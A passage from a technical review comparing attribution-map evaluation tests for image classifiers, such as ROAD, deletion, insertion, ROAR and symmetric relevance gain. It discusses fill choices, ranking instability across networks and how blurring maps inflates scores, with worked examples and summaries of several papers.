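Rong and colleagues attribute the agreement between the retrained and the original classifier to a smaller distribution shift, because the noisy linear fill keeps images closer to ordinary photographs. But a rank correlation uses only the order of the methods, so accuracy could fall by 30 points for every method without changing the correlation.

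The accuracies show how much retraining still matters. The table covers CIFAR-10 with the top-ranked half of the pixels removed.

| Attribution method | Fill | Retrained classifier | Original classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | fixed | 74.95 | 14.67 | 60.28 |
| | noisy linear | 67.52 | 45.63 | 21.89 |
| | GAN | 70.72 | 66.55 | 4.17 |
| SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop | fixed | 73.37 | 48.52 | 24.85 |
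| | noisy linear | 70.47 | 64.82 | 5.65 |
| | GAN | 72.85 | 69.64 | 3.21 |

For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the noisy linear fill cut the difference between the two classifiers from 60 points with the fixed fill to 22, which is still large. If the filled images had been just like the original classifier's training images, a new classifier trained on filled images should have had little advantage.

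Unfamiliar images may account for only some of the 22 points. The retrained classifier may also have learned to use other clues in the images or traces left by the mask, and these experiments can't separate the three causes.

The difference also depends on the attribution method. With the same number of pixels replaced, it was 22 points for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients and less than 6 for SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop. The Integrated Gradients version was ahead with both classifiers, but its lead was 19 points with the original classifier and only 3 after retraining. A researcher who uses ROAD scores to judge how much better one method is would therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who retrains.

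In LeRF order, by contrast, retraining made little difference. When the noisy linear fill replaced the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients ranked lowest, the retrained classifier reached 81.31 percent accuracy and the original 80.97 percent. The effect of the fill therefore depends much more on where the replaced pixels are than on how many there are. Low-scoring pixels may lie mostly in smooth background, where interpolation works well, or the classifier may rely little on those areas.

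### Other networks and datasets

Rong and colleagues tested one network per dataset, and all their methods came from two families. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) examined more varied cases in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They compared eight attribution methods, including the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepLIFT, on six convolutional networks and four datasets: ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (photographs of scenes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite images). They tested 13 pairs of network and dataset in both removal orders, for a total of 26 cases.

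Their main experiments used plain masking on the original classifier, without ROAD's interpolation. They ranked the methods by the area under the accuracy curve and called a rank correlation strong above 0.8, moderate between 0.6 and 0.8, and weak below that. For three of the networks on three of the datasets, they found:

- When only the network changed, 2 of 18 correlations were strong.
- When only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 were strong.
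- When only the removal order changed, none of 9 were strong.

Guided Backprop, for example, did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet in MoRF order, but was third from last with the same type of network on Food-101.

The rankings were stable across stages of one network's training. For ResNet-18 on the aerial images, the ranking after 200 passes through the training data differed from those after 100 and 150 by a single change. Measurement noise is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement in the other comparisons. The rankings could still be wrong, since a biased test can also give stable results.

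Duan and colleagues then applied ROAD to four randomly chosen cases: ResNet-18 on the aerial images and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each in both removal orders. None of the correlations between the four rankings was strong. They concluded that ROAD does no better than simple baselines on more varied networks and datasets.

The results contradict each other less than they seem to. By the study's thresholds, the correlation of 0.58 that Rong and colleagues reported for ROAD's two orders on CIFAR-10 would count as weak. Rong and colleagues claimed consistency between the two orders on the same network and dataset, which only two of the six pairs among the four cases test. The other four pairs compare different networks on different datasets. An attribution method might be more faithful for one network than for another, and a good test should then rank it differently. So the study does not prove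 that ROAD's rankings are wrong, but it is a good reason not to apply a ranking from one network to another.

The ranking also differed between datasets when Mehrotra and colleagues used ROAD in MoRF order to compare six methods on VGG16. Archipelago, which scores groups of image regions, came third on ImageNet but last on the bird photographs of CUB, while Integrated Gradients rose from fourth to second.

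The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that in ROAD tests on Food-101, LRP was the best of the eight methods in MoRF order and the worst in LeRF order. LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, accuracy fell faster when the least relevant pixels were removed first than when the most relevant were. Duan and colleagues consider this contrary to the facts and count it against ROAD.

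This pattern would be a flaw in ROAD only if we already knew that those attribution maps were good. A working test should show this pattern when a map is bad, as ROAD did for SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop on CIFAR-10. The sign of the attributions may also contribute to the pattern. If the researchers ranked pixels by signed value, LeRF removed the strongly negative ones first, and those can matter to the classifier.

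The supplement also describes ROAD as too slow for practical use, because its running time rises steeply with the share of pixels removed. The plots show running time in hours, on axes that extend to 4 hours for the aerial images and 15 for Food-101. The 33 seconds that Rong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of ROAD's speed on large photographs, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. However, Duan and colleagues call the growth exponential, which is hard to establish from measurements 20 percentage points apart. Their measurements also extend to 100 percent removal, where ROAD's equations no longer determine the replacement pixel values. Retraining also takes longer on large photographs, and they did not time it for comparison.

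Their own proposal, Meta-Rank, combines the rankings from all 26 cases into one score per method. Let $P_{pq}$ be the share of cases in which method $p$ ranks above method $q$. The scores $\kappa$ should then satisfy

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P_{pq}}{1 - P_{pq}}$$

for every pair of methods. If one method beats another in 20 of the 26 cases, for example, its score should be higher by $\log(20/6)$, or about 1.2. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so there are more equations than unknown scores, and in general the scores can only fit them approximately.

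Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The input gradient scored -0.05 and Guided Backprop -0.26. The scores sum to zero, so a negative score only means that a method did worse than average. By the formula, Input×Gradient would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56 percent of cases, which is close to a tie.

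Duan and colleagues did not use ROAD for this leaderboard, partly because it is slow and ranks methods inconsistently. They expect the errors from plain masking to partly cancel out over many different cases. Errors in different directions may cancel, but all six of their networks are convolutional, and a bias common to all convolutional networks would remain in the average. The top three methods on the leaderboard are also the three that they say lose accuracy faster in LeRF than in MoRF order under ROAD, so the leaderboard might look quite different if the removed pixels were filled in another way.

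## How does Remove and Debias compare with insertion and deletion?

Remove and Debias (ROAD), deletion and insertion all run the unchanged classifier on altered images. They differ in the order in which they remove pixels, what they fill the removed pixels with, which output they record and how they average it.

| Test | Order | Fill | Recorded output | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | top-ranked pixels removed first | black | probability of the predicted class | area under each image's curve, 0 to 100 percent removed |
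| Insertion | top-ranked pixels restored first | blurred copy of the image | probability of the predicted class | area under each image's curve, 0 to 100 percent restored |
| ROAD, MoRF | top-ranked pixels removed first | noisy interpolation | right or wrong label | accuracy over the dataset, 10 to 90 percent removed |
| ROAD, LeRF | bottom-ranked pixels removed first | noisy interpolation | right or wrong label | accuracy over the dataset, 10 to 90 percent removed |

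ROAD in MoRF order is close to deletion, but it fills in the removed pixels differently and measures accuracy instead of probability. ROAD in LeRF order is close to insertion in reverse, because removing the lowest-ranked 90 percent of pixels leaves the same pixels as restoring the highest-ranked 10 percent.

Insertion and ROAD use different backgrounds, though. Insertion starts from a blur of the whole photograph, which contains a coarse version of every pixel it will later insert. ROAD computes its background only from the pixels that are present. If those are a few spots on a goldfish, their orange spreads over the entire image. ROAD also recomputes its background at each percentage of pixels removed, while insertion's blurred background stays the same.

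Remove and Debias differs less from insertion and deletion in how it averages than it appears to in the table. The mean of the areas for many images equals the area under their mean curve, so averaging over images first gives the same result as averaging over percentages first. The result still depends on which percentages the test includes and how closely they are spaced.

The choice of recorded output may also matter little, at least over a large dataset. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (*Learn to Rank*, 2026) evaluated eight existing attribution methods and two versions of their own method on 50,000 ImageNet images. They removed the top-ranked pixels and recorded both the class probability, as in deletion, and the accuracy, as in ROAD. For each of two vision transformers, both measures gave the same ranking of all ten. The choice still matters on a single image, because accuracy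 can only be 0 or 1. The order of removal and the fill have much larger effects on the rankings.

### How the fill can decide the winner

A two-pixel example shows the effect of the fill. Suppose a classifier outputs $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2$. For the image $(1.0, 0.6)$, the output is 2.2. A good deletion ranking starts with the pixel whose removal lowers the output most.

| Fill | Output with pixel 1 removed | Output with pixel 2 removed | Better first choice |
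|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | pixel 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | pixel 1 |

Both rows use the same classifier and image, but the best ranking is reversed. Pixel 2 has the larger weight, so replacing it with 0 has a large effect. But its value is already close to 0.5, so replacing it with 0.5 changes little.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for any linear function $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the fill value $r_i$ lowers the output by

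$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

A pixel removed early keeps the output lower at every later step. The deletion area is therefore smallest if we remove pixels in decreasing order of their weight times the difference between their value and the fill. In the example, the two pixels tie at a fill of 0.2. Pixel 2 should go first if the fill is lower than that, and pixel 1 if it is higher. The same order is best for insertion, because restoring a pixel raises the output by the amount its removal lowered it.

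For a linear function, this quantity is the attribution that Integrated Gradients assigns to pixel $i$ when $r$ is the reference image. With a black reference, the attributions are 1.0 and 1.2, which puts pixel 2 first. This ranking is the best one if the test also fills with black and the worst one if it fills with 0.5. An attribution method can therefore do well simply because its reference matches the test's fill.

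In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) also use linear functions to show that the fill favours certain attribution methods. They prove that with a fill of 0, four methods reach the lowest possible deletion score. These are Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, occlusion (which blacks out one part of the image at a time and records the drop in output) and RISE (which scores pixels by the average output over many randomly masked copies). This result agrees with the rule for $r_i = 0$, although the published proof omits a minus sign.

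Their second proposition is wrong as stated. They claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel. On average, this noise adds 0.5 to a pixel, which raises the output by $0.5\,w_i$. Removing the pixels with the largest weights first therefore raises the output as early as possible, which gives the worst deletion score. In the two-pixel example, the gradient ranks pixel 2 first, and the output rises from 2.2 to 3.2 and then to 3.7. In the opposite order, the output is only 2.7 after the first removal, so the score is better. Their broader claim that the best method depends on the fill still holds, because the constant fills of 0 and 0.5 demonstrate it.

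ROAD's fill follows the rule only partly. If we remove a single pixel, $r_i$ is the weighted mean of its neighbours (plus noise that averages to zero), so the output falls by the pixel's weight times its contrast with its surroundings. A pixel in the middle of an even surface has almost no effect, however large its weight. But $r_i$ also changes when we remove the pixel's neighbours. For example, if a 3 by 3 square with the value 0.8 lies on a background of 0.2 and we remove only its centre, the fill restores the centre to 0.8. If we remove all nine pixels, the fill sets them all to 0.2. Because a pixel's effect depends on which others are missing, no fixed score per pixel gives the best order for every image. At low percentages, ROAD probably gives better scores to maps that mark edges and texture, or that cover a small object completely, than to maps that scatter their top pixels across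 even surfaces.

### Eleven fills, many rankings

Deep networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also measured the effect of the fill directly. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods and 11 fills:

- constant colours: black, the dataset's mean, its median, the image's own mean, or a random colour
- random noise: uniform or Gaussian
- shuffled pixels, drawn from the whole image or from a small area
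- an image with either the strengths or the positions of its component waves scrambled.

The deletion ranking of the methods changed considerably from one fill to another, and it was just as unstable for a vision transformer tested with nine fills. A researcher who reports only one fill could therefore, deliberately or not, choose one that favours a particular method.

Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues doubt that this makes them more trustworthy. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the most similar training image. On average, 80 percent of the area under an insertion curve came from out-of-distribution images. In deletion, 80 percent of the area came from a few steps in which the images were still fairly familiar.

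They suggest that the stable insertion rankings reflect how quickly each method brings the classifier back to familiar images. In theory, insertion should depend on the fill as much as deletion does, and for linear functions it does, so the steadier rankings must have another cause. On the vision transformer, insertion rankings were only slightly steadier than deletion rankings, and the fill affected them much more than it did on the ResNet-50.

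The 80 percent figures are only a rough guide to reliability, because they partly depend on the shapes of the curves. Much of the area under a deletion curve comes from the start, when the image is nearly intact and the probability is high. The probability there is almost the same for all methods, so this area contributes little to their ranking. The differences that decide the ranking may arise later, on images less familiar to the classifier.

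### Removing evidence without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill should remove information and keep the image familiar. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell on average as the fill replaced the image. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar, and none did well on both measures. Some fills were also not neutral. A ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for most of the images that contained only the fill.

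They therefore designed a fill for each network. They search for an image that makes every activation in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so that only the constants in the last layer determine the class scores. To keep the image fairly natural, they describe it as a sum of waves, fix the strength of each wave at the dataset's average, and adjust only the positions (phases) of the waves:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

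Here $r$ contains the fixed wave strengths and $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The results for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that an image can be empty for one network but not for another.

This fill achieved a better trade-off than the others, but the two measures partly guarantee that. When the activations are zero, no part of the class score depends on the image, and the distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set. Both arguments apply to an image made entirely of the fill, but the optimisation didn't include photographs with half their pixels replaced. Picard and colleagues also acknowledge that the search may not find the best image.

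ROAD's fill was not among the 11, and none of them interpolates from neighbouring pixels, so we don't know where it would fall on this trade-off. The results of Rong and colleagues suggest it would be towards the familiar end, since the original classifier stayed far more accurate with their fill than with a fixed colour. As with the fills that Picard and colleagues tested, that higher accuracy may be partly because the fill removes less evidence.

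### A husky in the snow

A fill computed from the image can put back the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but if a generative model fills the gap from the rest of the picture, it adds new snow and the prediction doesn't change. The prediction also stays the same when an unfaithful map marks the dog and the generative model replaces it with snow, so the test can't distinguish the two maps. In another of their examples, a random mask and a more structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction and identical deletion scores. They conclude that a fill should not depend on the image.

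The argument applies to ROAD in a weaker form. The linear fill continues the colour of the surrounding pixels, though it can't generate a scene. If the mask removes a tenth of the pixels, all in the snow, most gaps have white neighbours and are filled with white. A classifier that relies on the whiteness of the background is barely affected, but one that relies on the fine texture of snow loses its evidence because the fill doesn't reproduce texture.

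The result also depends on the percentage of pixels removed. Once the mask covers all the snow, only the dog remains, and interpolation spreads the colours at its edge across the background. This removes the evidence, but late in the curve. A faithful map should produce its steepest drop at the beginning, so ROAD in MoRF order would penalise it at the first few percentages. Deletion with a black fill would remove the snow from the start, but the black patches could mislead the classifier in other ways. The snow example therefore shows only that interpolation fails when the evidence is a large, even surface, not that a fixed colour is better.

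### Combining the two orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, accept that the fill affects the curves and look for a score in which this effect cancels out. They ran 40 versions of the removal test, combining five fills, four sizes of image region and two ResNet-50s. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, a colour taken from the image, pixels from a random training photograph, interpolation from surrounding pixels, and realistic content generated by a diffusion model. The interpolation, which comes from a standard image-processing library, is the fill most like ROAD's.

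They ranked six attribution methods and a random ordering with every version, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings in MoRF order and 23 in LeRF order. In one example comparing Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients came first in MoRF and last in LeRF when the removed regions were filled from training photographs. These two places were swapped when the diffusion model filled the regions.

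Their explanation starts with $R$, the area under the curve for a random ranking. Let $M$ be the area under a method's MoRF curve and $L$ the area under its LeRF curve, with all three curves using class probabilities between 0 and 1. The method improves on random by $R - M$ in MoRF order and by $L - R$ in LeRF order. Since $M$ can't fall below 0 and $L$ can't rise above 1, the largest possible improvements are $R$ and $1 - R$. If a fill disrupts the classifier so much that $R$ is 0.1, a perfect map can beat a random one by at most 0.1 in MoRF order, but by up to 0.9 in LeRF order. With a gentle fill, $R$ is high, so the larger possible improvement is in MoRF order.

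The experiments fit this account. As $R$ rose, the methods' MoRF curves moved further apart (a correlation of 0.88 between $R$ and the spread) and their LeRF curves moved closer together (-0.92). ROAD's fill disturbs the classifier less than a fixed colour does, so we expect its LeRF rankings to be less informative. This may help explain why ROAD's MoRF and LeRF rankings differed on Food-101, where many accuracy curves lay close together.

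Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements and call the result the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The random curve cancels out, so SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score if both use the same fill. It is twice the combined ROAD score that pytorch-grad-cam computes, apart from differences in the percentages and the recorded output. Samek and colleagues had earlier discussed a similar measure in an appendix to their early study of pixel flipping, but later work did not adopt it.

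SRG reduced the number of different rankings over the 40 versions to seven, and the remaining disagreements were about neighbouring and low-ranked methods. It also made the scores steadier. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF improvement and 0.0128 for the LeRF improvement, so the standard deviation was about a fifth as large.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and found that the SRG ranking still depended strongly on the fill. They attribute the different result to the earlier study's fills, which they say did not remove enough information. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because one of those fills, the random training photographs, made the classifier's confidence fall steeply. The earlier study also ranked only seven entries, including the random one, which leaves fewer near-ties than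 12 methods do, so counts of different rankings aren't comparable between the two studies. The safest reading is that SRG reduces the influence of the fill but doesn't eliminate it.

The two groups also disagree about what makes a fill good, though they measure nearly the same thing. Blücher and colleagues treat a high $R$ as a sign of reliability, because the classifier can still use the pixels that remain. Picard and colleagues treat low class scores as a sign that the fill has removed information. The diffusion model had the highest $R$, but a fill that restored the original photograph would score even higher. Neither measurement shows whether the classifier's remaining confidence comes from the pixels the test kept or from those it filled in.

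A stable ranking can also be wrong. In the final comparison by Blücher and colleagues, which used interpolation and 25 regions per image, the plain gradient scored 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and Input×Gradient only 0.05. But on the combined leaderboard of Duan and colleagues, Input×Gradient came first and the plain gradient was far behind. Part of the contradiction comes from averaging signed attributions over large regions, where positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging raised the score of Input×Gradient to 0.19. Each group made its ranking less sensitive only to the choices it varied.

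The same experiments give an estimate of how much a method gains from using the same fill as the test. Shapley values measure a region's importance by adding it to many combinations of other regions, so they need a fill for the absent regions. In the comparison that used interpolation, Shapley values computed with interpolation scored 0.47, and those computed with the dataset's mean colour scored 0.40. The mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, but 0.40 was still better than any other method's score in that comparison. Sharing a fill with the test can therefore determine which method ranks higher when scores are close, but it does not determine every ranking.

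### Two questions about the same map

Researchers noticed early on that tests of this kind disagree. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to scores for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Rong and colleagues cite the work's "alarmingly low agreement" among tests that don't retrain the classifier as part of their motivation for ROAD.

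Some of this disagreement would remain even with a perfect fill, because deletion tests whether the classifier can still classify the image without the top-ranked pixels, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough on their own. For a linear function, the same ranking is best for both tests, but the best rankings differ when a picture contains two clues and either is enough.

Suppose an image has four pixels, where pixels 1 and 2 form one clue and pixels 3 and 4 form another. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one clue is complete and 0 otherwise. Map A ranks the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, and map B ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4.

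| Pixels removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Map B, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Map B has the best possible deletion score, because removing its top two pixels breaks both clues. Map A has the best possible insertion score, because restoring its top two pixels completes one clue. Neither map is wrong about the classifier, but each scores poorly on the other test.

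SRG, which is insertion minus deletion, is 0 for both maps, the same as the average for a random ranking. A researcher who looked only at SRG would conclude that both maps were useless, although each is the best possible answer to one of the two questions. This can also happen in practice, because photographs often contain several clues to the same class.

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to describe such differences. They divide a test of faithfulness into three choices:

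- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results.

In these terms, ROAD in MoRF order differs from deletion mainly in the altered images it uses. Deletion and insertion differ both in their altered images and in which response counts as favourable. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

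They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify these choices. One of their examples is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but did not settle others. A similar argument applies to images. A developer who wants to know which patch to cover to change a wrong prediction is asking about deletion, while a doctor who wants to know whether a marked lesion was enough for the diagnosis is asking about insertion.

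### How recent papers use the scores

Researchers still regularly use insertion and deletion in 2026, often alongside ROAD. Schinagl and colleagues train a network called AHA to produce maps that score well on both insertion and deletion. They concede that these scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation and depend on the fill. In their evaluation, they average results over three fills: a black image, the mean colour and a blurred copy. Because they trained AHA on the same kind of score, they also evaluated it with ROAD and other measures, and report that it keeps its advantage.

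Deletion and insertion can still produce different rankings when results are averaged over three fills. On one transformer, ViT-B/16, they ranked the ten entries almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. On the closely related ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, the correlation was about 0.71. There, AHA without its optional fine-tuning for each image came second in deletion but fifth in insertion.

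Averaging over several fills doesn't make the result independent of the fill either. For a linear function, averaging the deletion score over several fills gives the same result as filling with their average. In the two-pixel example, averaging over fills of 0 and 0.5 is equivalent to a fill of 0.25, so pixel 1 should be deleted first. If we add a second dark fill close to 0, the average drops below 0.2, and pixel 2 should be deleted first. Real classifiers aren't linear, but the choice of fills can still affect the ranking. Separate results for each fill, which Schinagl and colleagues provide in their supplement, are more informative than the average alone.

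Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report insertion, deletion and ROAD results for their method SEAMS, which searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output. The paper uses confusingly similar names for opposite tests. In one table, "deletion" means removing the top-ranked pixels, and lower is better, while in another, "pixel deletion" means removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, and higher is better. The second is a LeRF test, so it is closer to insertion.

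Their results allow a rough comparison between a fixed fill and ROAD's fill for the same maps, both in LeRF order. One test replaces pixels with the mean colour and averages the class probability from 0 to 90 percent removal. The other uses ROAD's fill and records the probability only once, when the top 10 percent of the pixels remain. These are some of the results on ViT-B/16, in percent:

| Method | Mean colour, area | Rank of 10 | ROAD's fill, top 10 percent kept | Rank of 10 |
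|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 1 | 74.2 | 1 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 2 | 56.4 | 2 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 4 | 26.0 | 8 |
| A-LRP | 54.8 | 7 | 54.8 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 8 | 51.0 | 4 |

The top two methods stay in place, but LeGrad falls by four places, while A-LRP (a version of LRP for transformers) and Integrated Gradients each rise by four. The rank correlation is about 0.58 over all ten methods. On a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, it is about 0.37 for nine methods. We can't attribute the whole difference to the fill, because the tests also cover different percentages of pixels. LeGrad may rank the middle pixels well but the top tenth badly, in which case both results could be right.

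The percentages do matter for SEAMS itself. When Trędowicz and colleagues let its search run for 100 steps instead of 50, the area with the mean colour improved from 64.9 to 66.5. With ROAD's fill and only the top tenth kept, however, the class probability fell from 79.6 percent after 50 steps to 73.1 percent after 500, a worse result. They explain that a longer search selects fewer pixels and so leaves more of the top tenth without a meaningful order.

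### Which score suits which purpose

Deletion suits questions about a single prediction, such as whether the classifier would still detect a tumour without the marked area. Its main weakness is that the result can depend on the fill. It helps to check what the classifier predicts for an image made only of the fill, and to repeat the test with at least one very different fill. If changing the fill reverses the ranking of two maps, the test has not established which is more faithful.

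Insertion is better for testing whether a small region is enough to support a prediction. The starting image needs checking, because if the classifier already recognises the blurred photograph, restoring pixels can add little. A ranking that stays the same across several fills is not enough evidence to favour a method, since the altered images may all be unfamiliar to the classifier in similar ways.

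ROAD is most useful for comparing how well methods rank individual pixels across a whole dataset of photographs. Its interpolation works best when the removed pixels are scattered and the classifier relies on edges or texture. It is a poor choice if the classifier may rely on a large, even area such as snow or sky. For a single image, users can still fill in the removed pixels as ROAD does, but record the class probability instead of accuracy.

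SRG is convenient for comparing results from different fills, and any of these tests can produce the two curves it needs. Researchers should still report MoRF and LeRF separately, because an SRG near zero can come from a random map or from one that does well on only one of the two.

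## Can a map score better without saying more about the model?

Blurring an attribution map usually improves its removal score, even though the blur doesn't use the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) used this effect to criticize Remove and Retrain (ROAR) and extended the criticism to Remove and Debias (ROAD). They later revised the paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They support their criticism with a theorem about information and with experiments in which they filtered maps before testing them.

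### The data processing inequality

Altering an attribution map without using the classifier again, for example by blurring it or rounding its values, cannot add information about the classifier, because the classifier affects the altered map only through the original. This principle is called the data processing inequality.

Let $A$ be the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the altered map and $X$ the image. Let $Z$ be the classifier, treated as a random choice from several possible ones, since we can only gain information about something uncertain. If the alteration uses only $A$ and perhaps some unrelated random numbers, then

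$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

The condition on $X$ holds the image fixed, so that only differences between classifiers count. The proof uses the fact that the total information in both maps is the same whichever we receive first:

$$I(Z;A \mid X) + I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid A,X) = I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) + I(Z;A \mid \tilde{A},X)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the altered map gives no further information about the classifier to someone who has the original map. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows. The same limit applies to the mask and the filled image, because the test computes both from the altered map and the image.

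Song and colleagues use this as a check on removal tests. If a score measured only how much information a map contains about the classifier, no such alteration could raise the score.

### A counterexample with two pixels

The revised paper shows that the check can fail even for a two-pixel image, where a map stripped of all information about the model gets a better ROAR score. Here is one way to build such an example.

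Each pixel is black or white with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label depends only on pixel 1. The classifier is equally likely to rely on pixel 1 or pixel 2. The plain map marks the pixel the classifier relies on, so it contains 1 bit of information about the classifier. The stripped map always marks pixel 1, so it contains no information about the classifier.

ROAR removes the marked pixel and trains a new classifier. With the plain map, pixel 1 is missing in half the cases, and there the new classifier can only guess. In the other half, it gets every label right, so the average accuracy is 75 percent. With the stripped map, pixel 1 is always missing and accuracy is 50 percent. ROAR treats lower accuracy as better, so the stripped map scores better than the plain one.

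This result depends on retraining. The table adds two measurements for the original classifier, with a fixed fill in place of the marked pixel.

| | Plain map | Stripped map |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the classifier | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Accuracy after retraining | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the original classifier | 50% | 50% |
| Original classifier repeats its earlier prediction | 50% | 75% |

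ROAD measures the accuracy of the original classifier, and the two maps tie on that measure. The plain map scores better on a test that tracks the classifier's earlier prediction, as deletion does. The example therefore illustrates a known weakness of ROAR, which gives maps higher scores for finding where the data contain information about the label, but it doesn't show the same weakness in ROAD.

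### What happened when researchers filtered the maps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already noticed that smoothing a map helps its score. Their paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, introduced InputIBA, an attribution method that adds noise to the image and searches for the pixels the classifier still needs. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness explained the difference, and when they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the results became similar. They did not treat the smoother methods' small lead as evidence of better explanations.

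Song and colleagues tested the effect much more widely, on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). They used a ResNet-18 for the first two datasets and a ResNet-50 for the third. The maps came from methods such as the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly with squared attributions. They removed the top-ranked 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels and averaged the results over five runs.

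They applied one of two filters to each map before ranking the pixels. A Gaussian filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of one pixel. A maximum filter replaces each value with the largest one in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. Nine maps, three datasets and three removal rates gave 81 comparisons for each filter and each test.

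| Filter | ROAR score improved | ROAD score improved |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Maximum | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The direction of the effect is clear, although the 81 comparisons aren't independent, since each map appears at three removal rates. The counts don't measure the size of the improvement, which varied and was generally largest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was the main exception in the 2023 version of the paper, where filtering its maps had no consistent effect under ROAR. Those maps are already coarse, so a filter only a few pixels wide changes them little.

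### Did the ROAD runs use the original classifier?

Rong and colleagues defined ROAD as a test that does not retrain the classifier, but Song and colleagues probably did retrain it in their ROAD runs. Their revised paper measures accuracy after retraining for both tests, and its appendix describes the training strategy for the ROAD experiments. That description could refer to training the original classifiers, but the two passages together suggest that the runs combined ROAD's noisy linear fill with retraining.

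If so, the 78 and 76 improvements come from a close variant of ROAD. The result plausibly carries over to ROAD itself, since Rong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two versions in MoRF order on CIFAR-10. But even if both versions rank different methods similarly, filtering a single map may not have the same effect on both scores.

The effect could be weaker without retraining. Scattered removal disturbs the texture of the whole image, while a solid mask leaves the rest of the image untouched. The original classifier wasn't trained on images disturbed in this way, so its accuracy could drop for grainy maps, offsetting some of the advantage of blurry ones. Repeating the 81 comparisons with the original classifier would show whether the effect is weaker.

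### Measuring blurriness

Song and colleagues measure blurriness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. For a mask with values $m_{i,j}$ of 0 or 1, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\,|m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}|\,\big)$$

A mask's total variation is the number of places where a removed pixel shares a side with a kept one. Away from the border, sixteen isolated pixels have a total variation of 64, while a 4 by 4 square has 16. A blurrier map gives more compact masks and so a lower total variation.

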